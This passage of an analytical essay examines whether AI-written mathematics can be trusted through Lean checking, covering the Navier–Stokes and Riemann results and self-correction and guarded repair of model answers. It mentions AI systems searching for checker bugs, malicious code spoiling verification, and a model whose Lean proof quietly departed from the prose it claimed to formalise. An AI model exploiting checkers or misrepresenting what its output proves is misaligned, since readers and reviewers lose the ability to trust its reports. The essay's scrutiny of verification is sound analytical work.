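That prediction now looks wrong. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, pointed to impressive results from software that helps people construct and check formal proofs. They agreed that proof is a social activity but thought formal verification could support it. The 1979 paper itself also contains an awkward example. Programmers had used the Reverse Cuthill-McKee algorithm for years because it did better than its predecessor in tests and in production, long before anyone could show why. De Millo and colleagues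 sided with the programmers. They were content to accept software on its record, and they opposed formal proof as a substitute for use and criticism.

After OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, two of the three, DeMillo and Lipton (2026), returned to the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They apply it to proofs that an AI system writes in Lean, a formal language in which a small program can check every step. Their three objections concern specification, regress and utility.

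On specification, they argue that someone must first translate the mathematical question into Lean, and that a bad translation yields a correct proof of a different statement. They illustrate this with Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler could not exclude such solids because the necessary concepts did not exist in 1750, and mathematicians took about another century to find the right definition.

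The regress objection is that the checker is also software, it runs on other software, and people wrote all of it. DeMillo and Lipton cite flaws in Lean that let invalid AI-generated proofs through in 2026, including a widely publicised "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Independent checkers missed the errors too. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a single false statement in a shared library could corrupt every result that depends on it.

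They add that a mathematician must also trust the model that wrote the proof. This claim is mostly wrong, because the checker's verdict depends on the finished proof, whoever wrote it. Who wrote it matters only because a system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept is more likely than a person to hit on a bug in the checker.

On utility, they ask what anyone would gain even if the translation were perfect and the checker had no bugs. They answer that the verdict conveys one bit of information, while the value of a proof lies in the techniques others can take from it. They consider the manuscript effectively useless if a graduate student cannot learn a new way of thinking from it. They suggest that developers pick one theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and take questions from the audience.

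A mathematician writing in Nautilus makes a similar point with compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI machines build an image from fewer scans. Its inventors needed to understand several fields deeply. The writer also claims that people cannot apply mathematics without knowing why it works. That is too strong, because engineers apply formulas every day without having read the proofs. More plausibly, people need to understand a result to extend it to new problems.

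The utility argument is about understanding, since DeMillo and Lipton grant that the theorem is true. The specification and regress arguments are about truth, but neither requires anyone to follow the proof. For regress, using better checkers, and more of them, reduces the risk of a bug. For specification, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that a person has to read the formal statement and judge whether it means what mathematicians were asking. No program can take over this judgement completely, because it would need a formal version of the question to compare with the statement, and someone would have to judge that version too.

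The statement is usually much shorter than the proof. In one set of AI-written Lean proofs that Kallel and El Louadi measured, the statement files were about a quarter of one per cent the size of the proof files. The statement files also contained 218 custom definitions, so only a specialist could say whether they were right. Small slips matter, as in a flaw that Kallel and El Louadi cite from the work on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The argument established a bound with a constant that could differ between packings, but the intended claim needed one constant for all of them.

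Kallel and El Louadi also give a reason for reading proofs that does bear on whether a result is true. Someone who works through an argument line by line has to understand what it is about, and so tends to notice if the statement being proved is wrong. Mechanical checking saves that work but also removes this protection.

### Intellectual debt

According to its package insert, nobody knows how the drug modafinil keeps people awake. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) calls this kind of missing explanation a debt, by analogy with "technical debt", the problems programmers accumulate when they patch software in a hurry. He thinks it is often worthwhile to use something before anyone can explain it, but he worries that machine learning extends the practice from drugs to almost every field at once.

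People who don't know why a system works cannot easily predict which unusual cases it will get wrong. Students at MIT altered a photo of a cat in a way nobody could see, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole. Unexplained systems may also affect each other. Zittrain describes two Amazon booksellers. One always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other charged 1.27059 times the first's. Each round of adjustments raised both prices by about 27%, until a used biology book cost more than $1.7 million. He also fears for basic science, because private companies hold much of the useful data and may settle for answers that work without an explanation.

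The booksellers example is a poor argument for requiring that someone follow the reasons, though. Anyone could have understood either pricing rule in a minute, but the price still rose out of control because nobody was watching how the two rules interacted. London's warning about plausible but mistaken theories also applies here.

Still, relying on many answers can make a conclusion less likely to be true. If a conclusion depends on twenty answers, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is about 82%. Someone who knows only the track record for single answers could easily miss this. Zittrain suggests keeping a "balance sheet" of where people have relied on unexplained answers, and storing copies of the data and algorithms so that researchers can study them later. Both would be useful even if nobody can follow the reasons today.

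### When opacity bears on belief

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that how much opacity matters depends on what people do with the output. In one of his cases, from knot theory, researchers suspected that certain geometric properties of a knot were connected to an algebraic quantity called its signature, so they trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry. The network was about 78% accurate, compared with about 25% for chance, which was good evidence of some connection. The researchers then measured which inputs most affected the network's predictions, found three that stood out, and used them to formulate a conjecture.

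Duede places the network in the "context of discovery", where an output only has to suggest what is worth pursuing. The mathematicians justify the final result with a proof, which is just as good if nobody ever learns how the network made its predictions. He contrasts this with the "context of justification", where people treat the output itself as the finding, as when deep learning predicts protein shapes. He argues that scientists would normally want to examine the reasons behind such a finding, and that opacity prevents them from doing so.

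Duede develops the second half of this in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), arguing that a good score on test data cannot justify belief by itself. Developers can often train many networks that do equally well on a test but behave very differently in use. In some kinds of data, extreme cases are so common and varied that even a large test set leaves out many that will come up later. If researchers could read the networks, they could discard the ones that relied on accidental patterns, such as the snow behind the wolves.

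This argument is about truth, and it is stronger than the others because it explains why a good record might not continue. A reliabilist can answer that developers could also tell the networks apart by testing them under more varied conditions, but they can only test conditions that somebody thinks of. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such systems, on grounds that differ from those for trusting instruments or human experts. He thinks philosophers have yet to work out what those grounds are.

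Under his distinction, the same output can be a finding or a suggestion. A predicted protein shape is a finding if a biologist publishes it as it stands, and a suggestion if she then measures the protein in the laboratory. If a lawyer reads the manager's contract and independently reaches the same "yes", the model's opacity gives the manager no further reason to doubt that answer. If nobody reads the contract, the manager has only the model's record, and she cannot tell whether an exception hidden in an annex is the kind of thing the model gets wrong.

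## The case for checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was wrong. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois found a proof that works, but nobody could read all of it. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that any smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one of them. A computer then ran for over 1,000 hours to show that such a map cannot contain any of them, so no such map exists.

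The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians can survey a proof from beginning to end, and that nobody had done so for the proof of the four-color theorem. Anyone who accepts the theorem has to believe that a machine in Illinois worked properly, and this belief rests on experience because it is about a physical object. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer takes much the same form.

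The usual reply is that a result deserves belief if somebody can test it by a simple method, however it was produced. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that a small general-purpose program can check in full, including the part Appel and Haken had left to their computer. People then had to trust only a checker that had also been used on many unrelated proofs, instead of software written for this one theorem.

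Human readers do not always do better. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees worked on it for four years and then said they were "99% sure". Hales responded by organising a formal proof that a machine could check, which took from 2003 to 2014.

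*Asking the Right Question* (2026) applies the idea to AI by having a person check the short, readable part of an argument while a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. This works if someone can state the question precisely enough for a machine, which nobody can yet do for the manager's question about her contract. The position is strongest in mathematics.

### How Lean checks a proof

In *Lean*, a presentation of the system he created, Leonardo de Moura tells users that they need to trust only the kernel, the small program that makes the final check, and not him or his automation. A very simple theorem shows how this works: if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true.

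1. Someone writes the statement in Lean. Lean treats a statement as a type, which describes what would count as a proof of it. A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A in first place and a proof of B in second. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, usually as a series of short commands called tactics. A large program, the elaborator, expands these into a proof term, which spells out every step. Here the proof term is the function that takes a pair and swaps its two members.
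3. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. The function receives a proof of A followed by a proof of B and returns them in the opposite order, so it proves what the statement requires. If the author had forgotten the swap, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the file.

A research proof needs far more steps, but the kernel checks each one the same way. Bugs in the elaborator do little harm, because the kernel rejects a faulty proof term. In *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms, and think it suits AI for that reason. In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten open problems. The model that found the arguments also wrote the Lean versions, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.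 Using an AI system to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language is called autoformalisation.

A Lean file can compile without containing a complete proof, because authors can write "sorry" where a proof should go and Lean only gives a warning. The American Institute of Mathematics has a list of open problems in this form, with the Riemann hypothesis stated in one line followed by "sorry". Authors can also add their own assumptions as axioms. Users therefore ask Lean to list everything a theorem depends on, and normally expect at most its three standard axioms.

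Kernels have had bugs, and one remedy is to write several kernels and run them on the same files. If two disagree about a file, at least one has a bug. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presented the first complete checker for the current version of Lean other than the official one. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official checker but can check all of Mathlib, the shared library on which most Lean proofs build. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, now runs the same tests on kernels written in Rust, Haskell, C#, the typesetting language TeX and several other languages.

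Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another. This is probably true of programming errors, but the argument is less reassuring for mistakes in the rules that all the programmers follow. Independent checkers also missed the errors in the invalid proofs that DeMillo and Lipton cite.

Two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. These proofs rest on assumptions too, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

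### What a reader still has to trust

Someone who hears that Lean has verified a theorem, and wants to believe the theorem for that reason, relies on several things:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians wanted to ask. This includes every definition in it, and the definitions behind those.
- The axioms are acceptable. As Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, points out, a proof assistant establishes a statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used.
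- The kernel has no bug that affects this proof, and the compiler and the hardware worked.
- Nothing in the files interfered with the check. Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, and cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in the software or the proof files can spoil the verification.
- The people who report a successful check really ran it, and on the right files. Readers who run it themselves can cross this one off.

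Malicious code is seldom a problem with honest authors, but someone who badly wants a proof to pass might use it. In the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2025), Violeta Hernández recalls that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, other users immediately responded with ways to cheat it. Checkers can guard against malicious code by exporting the proof as data and examining that, without running any of the author's code. A tool called Comparator confirms that a file proves exactly the statement someone else specified.

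Neither defence shows whether the specified statement was the right one. Xataka lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published on 12 November 2026 for any result "verified in Lean". Is the statement correct? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Programs can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first is the judgement that Kallel and El Louadi reserve for a person.

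### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had found a flow that does break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that checking the result in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in it.

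OpenAI published a written proof alongside the Lean code. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper. That estimate is very rough, and it counts hours of human labour, whereas the 17 hours are clock time for an unknown number of agents. Still, formalising a paper of this length used to take many people many years, so hardly anyone could require it before accepting a proof.

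The result also shows why someone must read the statement carefully. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes it as a forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official description of the prize problem allows a smooth force in the versions where the task is to prove a breakdown. But someone who knows only that "Navier–Stokes is solved" might conclude that a fluid can blow up without any outside force, and checking the proof with a kernel would not correct that impression.

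### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that some unformalised results might have flaws.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two had borrowed. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and updating an old citation. Infobae credits outside experts for the withdrawals, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit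 found the problems.

Neither 0.4% (3 divided by 722) nor 2.4% (which includes the revisions) is the model's error rate, for several reasons.

Most importantly, the counts include only mistakes that somebody found and OpenAI acted on within a day. Very few people had read any of the manuscripts by then. Buzzard looked at 30 in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He expected the community to need time before accepting the results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half of the collection.

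The manuscripts are not independent either. They form 372 families, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The three withdrawals came from a single wrong sign, so they amount to one mistake. The 14 revisions cannot all be added to the count of mistakes, because a revision may supply a hypothesis the theorem needs to be true or may only update a citation.

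International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published only the results it judged significant enough. The share of wrong proofs could be much higher in everything the model wrote than in the published part. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

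A useful estimate of the error rate would separate formalised from unformalised results. Specialists could draw unformalised manuscripts at random, one per family, and check each in full. If they checked 30 and found no serious mistake, they could put the failure rate below about 9.5%, by the same calculation as for the manager's contracts. That would take months of expert work and still leave a wide margin. The rate hardly matters for a formalised result, because anyone can check the result itself. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

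### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out. Some zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with the company's AI model, Claude.

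He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no proof that a person could read, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own account of them "might make zero sense". Since even he could not follow all of the proof at the time of the announcement, this is a nearly pure case of checking the answer instead of the reasoning.

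HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A person reading one line per second without a break would need 201 days. The con-leche kernel took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check it, and another independent kernel, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes.

Alpöge claimed both the ordinary hypothesis and the generalised one. Mathematicians use "generalised" for claims of different breadth. The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) states that the code covers the ordinary hypothesis and the generalised one for all Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and help describe, for instance, the primes that end in 7. The code does not cover wider classes of functions.

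The formal statement is unusually reliable because the code proves a statement that was already defined in Mathlib, and that Alpöge did not write. The statement is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Anyone reading the statement has to get details like this right.

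Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the project behind this part of Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit his proof. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions in the project, and a badly wrong definition would probably have caused trouble in that proof. DeMillo and Lipton's worry about specification therefore has much less force here than with a new file full of custom definitions.

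On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement, quoted in Mint, that "both the statement and the proof" are correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement. Neither is entirely neutral about whether Lean works, but Sutherland, at MIT, ran his own checks and published the log. All the files compiled, the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and two comparison tools confirmed that the theorems match the specified statements. Dozens of other people also compiled the code.

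Some of Sutherland's additional checks were still running on 22 November, including the official kernel's pass through the complete exported proof. Xataka reports that all the kernels accepted the proof, and that Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, called himself "98 or 99 percent certain", according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

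Neither Xataka nor the Hindustan Times mentions any later challenge to the statement or the code, though few people have had time to study the argument. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The listing doesn't imply that the institute doubts the proof, because its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. A file that a computer accepts in minutes may not meet the last condition until people understand it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft explaining the methods.

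### When the written proof is a different proof

OpenAI published two versions of its Navier–Stokes proof, one in prose and one in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean kernel's acceptance of the Lean version does not show that the prose proof is correct. They begin with an example from school algebra.

Bastounis and his co-authors gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relies on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that neither factor is negative. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0, the factor x − 1 is negative and the product is −1, but p(0) is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and its proof compiled. The Lean proof is valid, so the theorem is true, but the user's argument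 is still wrong.

The paper traces this to how success is measured in autoformalisation. An AI system writes a Lean proof using the prose as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. The procedure doesn't test whether the proof still follows the reasoning in the prose. If the prose contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from the prose.

They found two such departures in the Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns an estimate in Lemma 8.6, which limits the size of a function's first m derivatives. The paper's estimate uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 because it sums an infinite series differently. Each additional derivative makes the terms of the series shrink faster by one power, and the operation in the lemma removes one power. The paper's four additional derivatives therefore leave terms that shrink like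 the third power, which is fast enough for its series to have a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a series whose terms shrink like the fourth power, so it has to assume more about the input.

The other concerns a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version contains an additional quantity, which measures how steeply the velocity changes, and reaches its bound by a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues could not derive the paper's bound from the Lean version.

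They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

That reply is reasonable but incomplete. Lee says that people who formalise proofs by hand often change the argument too. In a project on sphere packing, he and others replaced a technical part of the published proof with a more direct argument because it was easier to formalise. But they knew what they had changed and said so. Readers of OpenAI's paper had to discover the change themselves, and Bastounis and his co-authors call the comparison delicate and very time-consuming.

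How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can ignore the prose. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in her own work needs somebody to referee the paper in the ordinary way, because the Lean theorem supports only the version with five derivatives. So does a student who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true, because Lean does not guarantee that the paper's argument holds. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid this, since someone would have to check the translation too.

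Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. They show that the task is harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which is impossible to solve in general. This rules out a perfect translator for every possible text, but it doesn't measure how often a good translator goes wrong on ordinary papers. The two discrepancies don't measure that either, because the researchers went looking for them in one proof.

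### Whether Lean is another Simon

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He says he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman thinks of a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who refuses to believe anything until forced to. Lean does part of the sceptic's job mechanically. But a human sceptic also learns from the dialogue. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail, and will see from the failure why it is impossible. A person who receives a certificate doesn't gain this understanding. *Epistemic Value of Proof* similarly criticises researchers in automated proof for treating correctness as the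 ultimate goal of mathematics. These objections, like DeMillo and Lipton's point about utility, are good reasons to want more than a certificate, but not to doubt the theorem.

The charge of appealing to authority is about belief, and it is correct for most people. Nearly everyone who now believes the Riemann hypothesis because of Lean has read a news report about a check that other people ran. Even someone who runs the kernel at home relies on its programmers and on the computer, so Tymoczko was right that some of the evidence is about machines.

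By Friedman's standard, though, mathematicians do not know most of the theorems they use, because they have read the proofs of only a few. They rely on referees, as the editors did with the Kepler conjecture. A proof checker's authority is also easier to challenge than Simon's. Its rules are public, anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and anyone who distrusts the kernel can write another, as several people have.

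OpenAI's announcement of 26 October is a better match for "Simon says". The company said its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Outsiders can't check the reasoning or the answer, so for now they must rely on the model's record and the company's word.

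## The case for repairing outputs

If a lawyer tells the manager that the model's "yes" is wrong, the manager still needs a usable answer. The next day, the company can start using its second program, which looks for restrictions on termination, without first finding out why the model missed the annex. It can switch the program off if it causes trouble. Only the vendor can retrain the model, and retraining would take longer and might change the model's answers to other questions.

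Providers often prefer to leave their models alone too. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *GlitchPatch* that most providers have built and tested their software around one fixed version of a model, so any change inside the model can mean testing everything again. A provider who discovers a fault typically needs what they call "a fast, reversible fix". This may leave the underlying fault in place, but it stops users from getting the wrong answer in the meantime, which matters most in an emergency.

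But a repair step can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Its harm rate is the share of originally correct answers that it changes in this way.

### When repair raises accuracy

Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions. A detector looks for suspicious answers, and a reviser then changes some of those it flags. The detector flags a share d of the wrong answers, and the reviser fixes a share r of these. The detector also flags a share f of the right answers, and the reviser breaks a share h of these. Since wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, the step gains (1 − a)dr and loses afh:

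net gain = (1 − a)dr − afh.

The harm rate is fh. As an example, take a detector that flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, with a reviser that fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and breaks a fifth of the flagged right ones. Here is what happens to 1,000 answers:

| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 60 | 12 |
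| Wrong answers fixed | 30 | 6 |
| Right answers flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Right answers broken | 18 | 19.6 |
| Net change | +12 | −13.6 |

The same step raises the accuracy of the weaker model by 1.2 percentage points and lowers that of the better model by 1.36, because the better model makes fewer mistakes for the step to fix and gives more correct answers for it to spoil. Gains and losses are equal when a = dr/(dr + fh), which here is 0.3/0.32, or 93.75%. So when a company upgrades its model, an unchanged repair step that used to raise accuracy may start to lower it.

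*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) expresses the same relation using two rates: the share of wrong answers recovered (dr) and the harm rate (fh). Either rate can change when the model improves. A better model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to fix, but the model may also be less likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The formula also gives equal weight to fixing an answer and breaking one. With the 90% model, the step fixes 30 answers and breaks 18, so it is not worthwhile if the harm from breaking an answer is more than about 1.7 times the benefit of fixing one. If a wrong "yes" would do the manager far more harm than a wrong "no", she should demand much better evidence before letting a program change "no" to "yes" than before letting it make the reverse change.

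A company can avoid broken answers altogether if it blocks flagged answers and passes the questions to a person. With the detector above, blocking lowers the share of delivered answers that are wrong from 10% to 4.7% for the weaker model, and from 2% to 0.9% for the better one. But the lawyer then has to spend time on the blocked questions. For the better model, she has to deal with 110 questions out of 1,000, 98 of which the model had already answered correctly.

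### Models that correct themselves

The easiest way to repair an answer is to ask the model that gave it to review and revise it, and early studies reported that this could improve answers considerably. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by having models answer a question, criticise the answer, and answer again. On 200 problems sampled from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The weaker GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a test of common sense. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and a request to reconsider can push the model towards one of them.

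They traced the earlier gains to three features of the experiments:

- Some researchers had used the known correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K, but only because nobody asked it to revise an answer that was already right. In the formula, this sets f to zero. Anyone who has the correct answers doesn't need the model's.
- Some had compared several rounds of work with a single answer. When copies of a model debated a problem and produced nine responses in total, they reached 83.0%. A simple majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.
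- In a writing task, the instructions for revising had been more informative than the original instructions. With the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

The title's "cannot" is now too strong. Zhang tested 29 openly available models on three sets of questions, which makes 82 combinations of model and test. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them: 20 of 28 on yes-or-no questions about a text, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. In the other 43, accuracy stayed the same or rose, sometimes by a lot. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Its starting score was very low for problems at this level, so part of the gain may come from a poor first attempt, as in the writing task.

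Even in that case, self-correction did a lot of harm. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 381 wrong answers but broke 44 of its 230 right ones, a harm rate of 19.1%. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-70B broke only 5.4% of its right answers and fixed 35% of its wrong ones, the same share as the smaller model. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 percentage points, because 89% of its initial answers were right.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their yes-or-no answers. All five lowered average accuracy, though the neutral wording lowered it least. With more forceful requests to change the answer, the number of correct answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

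Other work suggests why models find this hard. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models. The most accurate, DeepSeek, was right 94% of the time but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude. DeepSeek made few errors, so its exact correction rate is uncertain. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and Claude only 10.1%, yet Claude corrected slightly more. Recognising a mistake and fixing it seem to be largely separate abilities. *PHRBench* (2026) likewise found that models rarely correct a false premise in their own reasoning, although larger models do so more often. Even after correcting the premise, a model can still get the answer wrong.

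Models may have difficulty correcting their reasoning partly because it is presented as their own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested Qwen-72B on 30 maths problems it had previously failed, showing it the faulty reasoning again. The model corrected 16.7% of the errors when the reasoning was labelled as its own earlier work, and 53 percentage points more when the same text was labelled as memory. But the sample included only failures, so the test could not measure how often the model would change right answers to wrong ones. The gain might be smaller, or even negative, on ordinary questions.

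Developers can also train models to correct themselves. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods produce models that revise often but end up less accurate than models that revise less. Zhang tried to make revision selective by adding a "gate" outside the model, which uses the first answer to determine whether to request a revision. On the yes-or-no questions, always revising lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. On the questions about cause, however, always revising raised another model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate blocked the useful revisions and left it at 56.1%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the records do not establish that every gate was tested on fresh questions.

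### Guarded repair

A stricter approach is to keep the original answer unless there is definite evidence for a new one. Xia (2026), in *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, built a system that does this for arithmetic word problems:

1. Fixed rules examine the first model's written solution. They look for sums that don't add up, numbers in the problem that the solution never uses, and words such as "each" or "fewer than" that it may have misread. A solution without serious warnings stays as it is.
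2. For a flagged solution, a second model writes up to three new ones.
3. Fixed rules test the new solutions. A new solution has to be free of serious warnings and show a calculation that leads to its final answer. The first one to pass replaces the original, and if none passes, the original stands.

No language model helps decide whether to accept an answer. Xia ran the system on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, of which the first model had got 58 wrong. The rules flagged 43 of these. The second model answered 25 of those correctly, and the system accepted 17 of the correct answers, which raised accuracy from 95.60% to 96.89%. The rules also flagged 465 right answers, more than a third of the total, but the system replaced none of them with a wrong answer.

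A detector that raises many false alarms need not do much harm if the test for accepting a change is strict. In one problem, the first answer, 803, was right, and the second model proposed 760.42 because it had interpreted the interest differently. The rules rejected the change. But a strict test can also reject correct changes. In a problem about calories, the second model corrected a wrong answer of 31 to 525, but the rules rejected the correction because of a leftover warning.

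For comparison, Xia had the second model solve every problem afresh and accepted all its answers. This corrected 13 wrong answers but replaced 47 right ones with wrong ones. Xia calls the second model the stronger one, but it got only 93.03% of these problems right, fewer than the first model. A company that replaces every answer with a second model's gets the second model's accuracy, and it can do better than both models only by choosing well between their answers.

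The clean result, with no right answers broken, was partly luck. Xia repeated the repair three times on the same first solutions. The system fixed 19 errors and broke no right answers in the first run, fixed 13 and broke 1 in the second, and fixed 12 and broke 2 in the third. On samples from another set of problems, where a much weaker model had written the first answers, the system raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points and broke between 0 and 6 right answers per thousand problems.

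The table compares these results with Zhang's. I calculated the break-even point from the formula, assuming the rates stay the same at other levels of accuracy.

| Repair step | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Net change (points) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B revises itself, GSM8K (Zhang) | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
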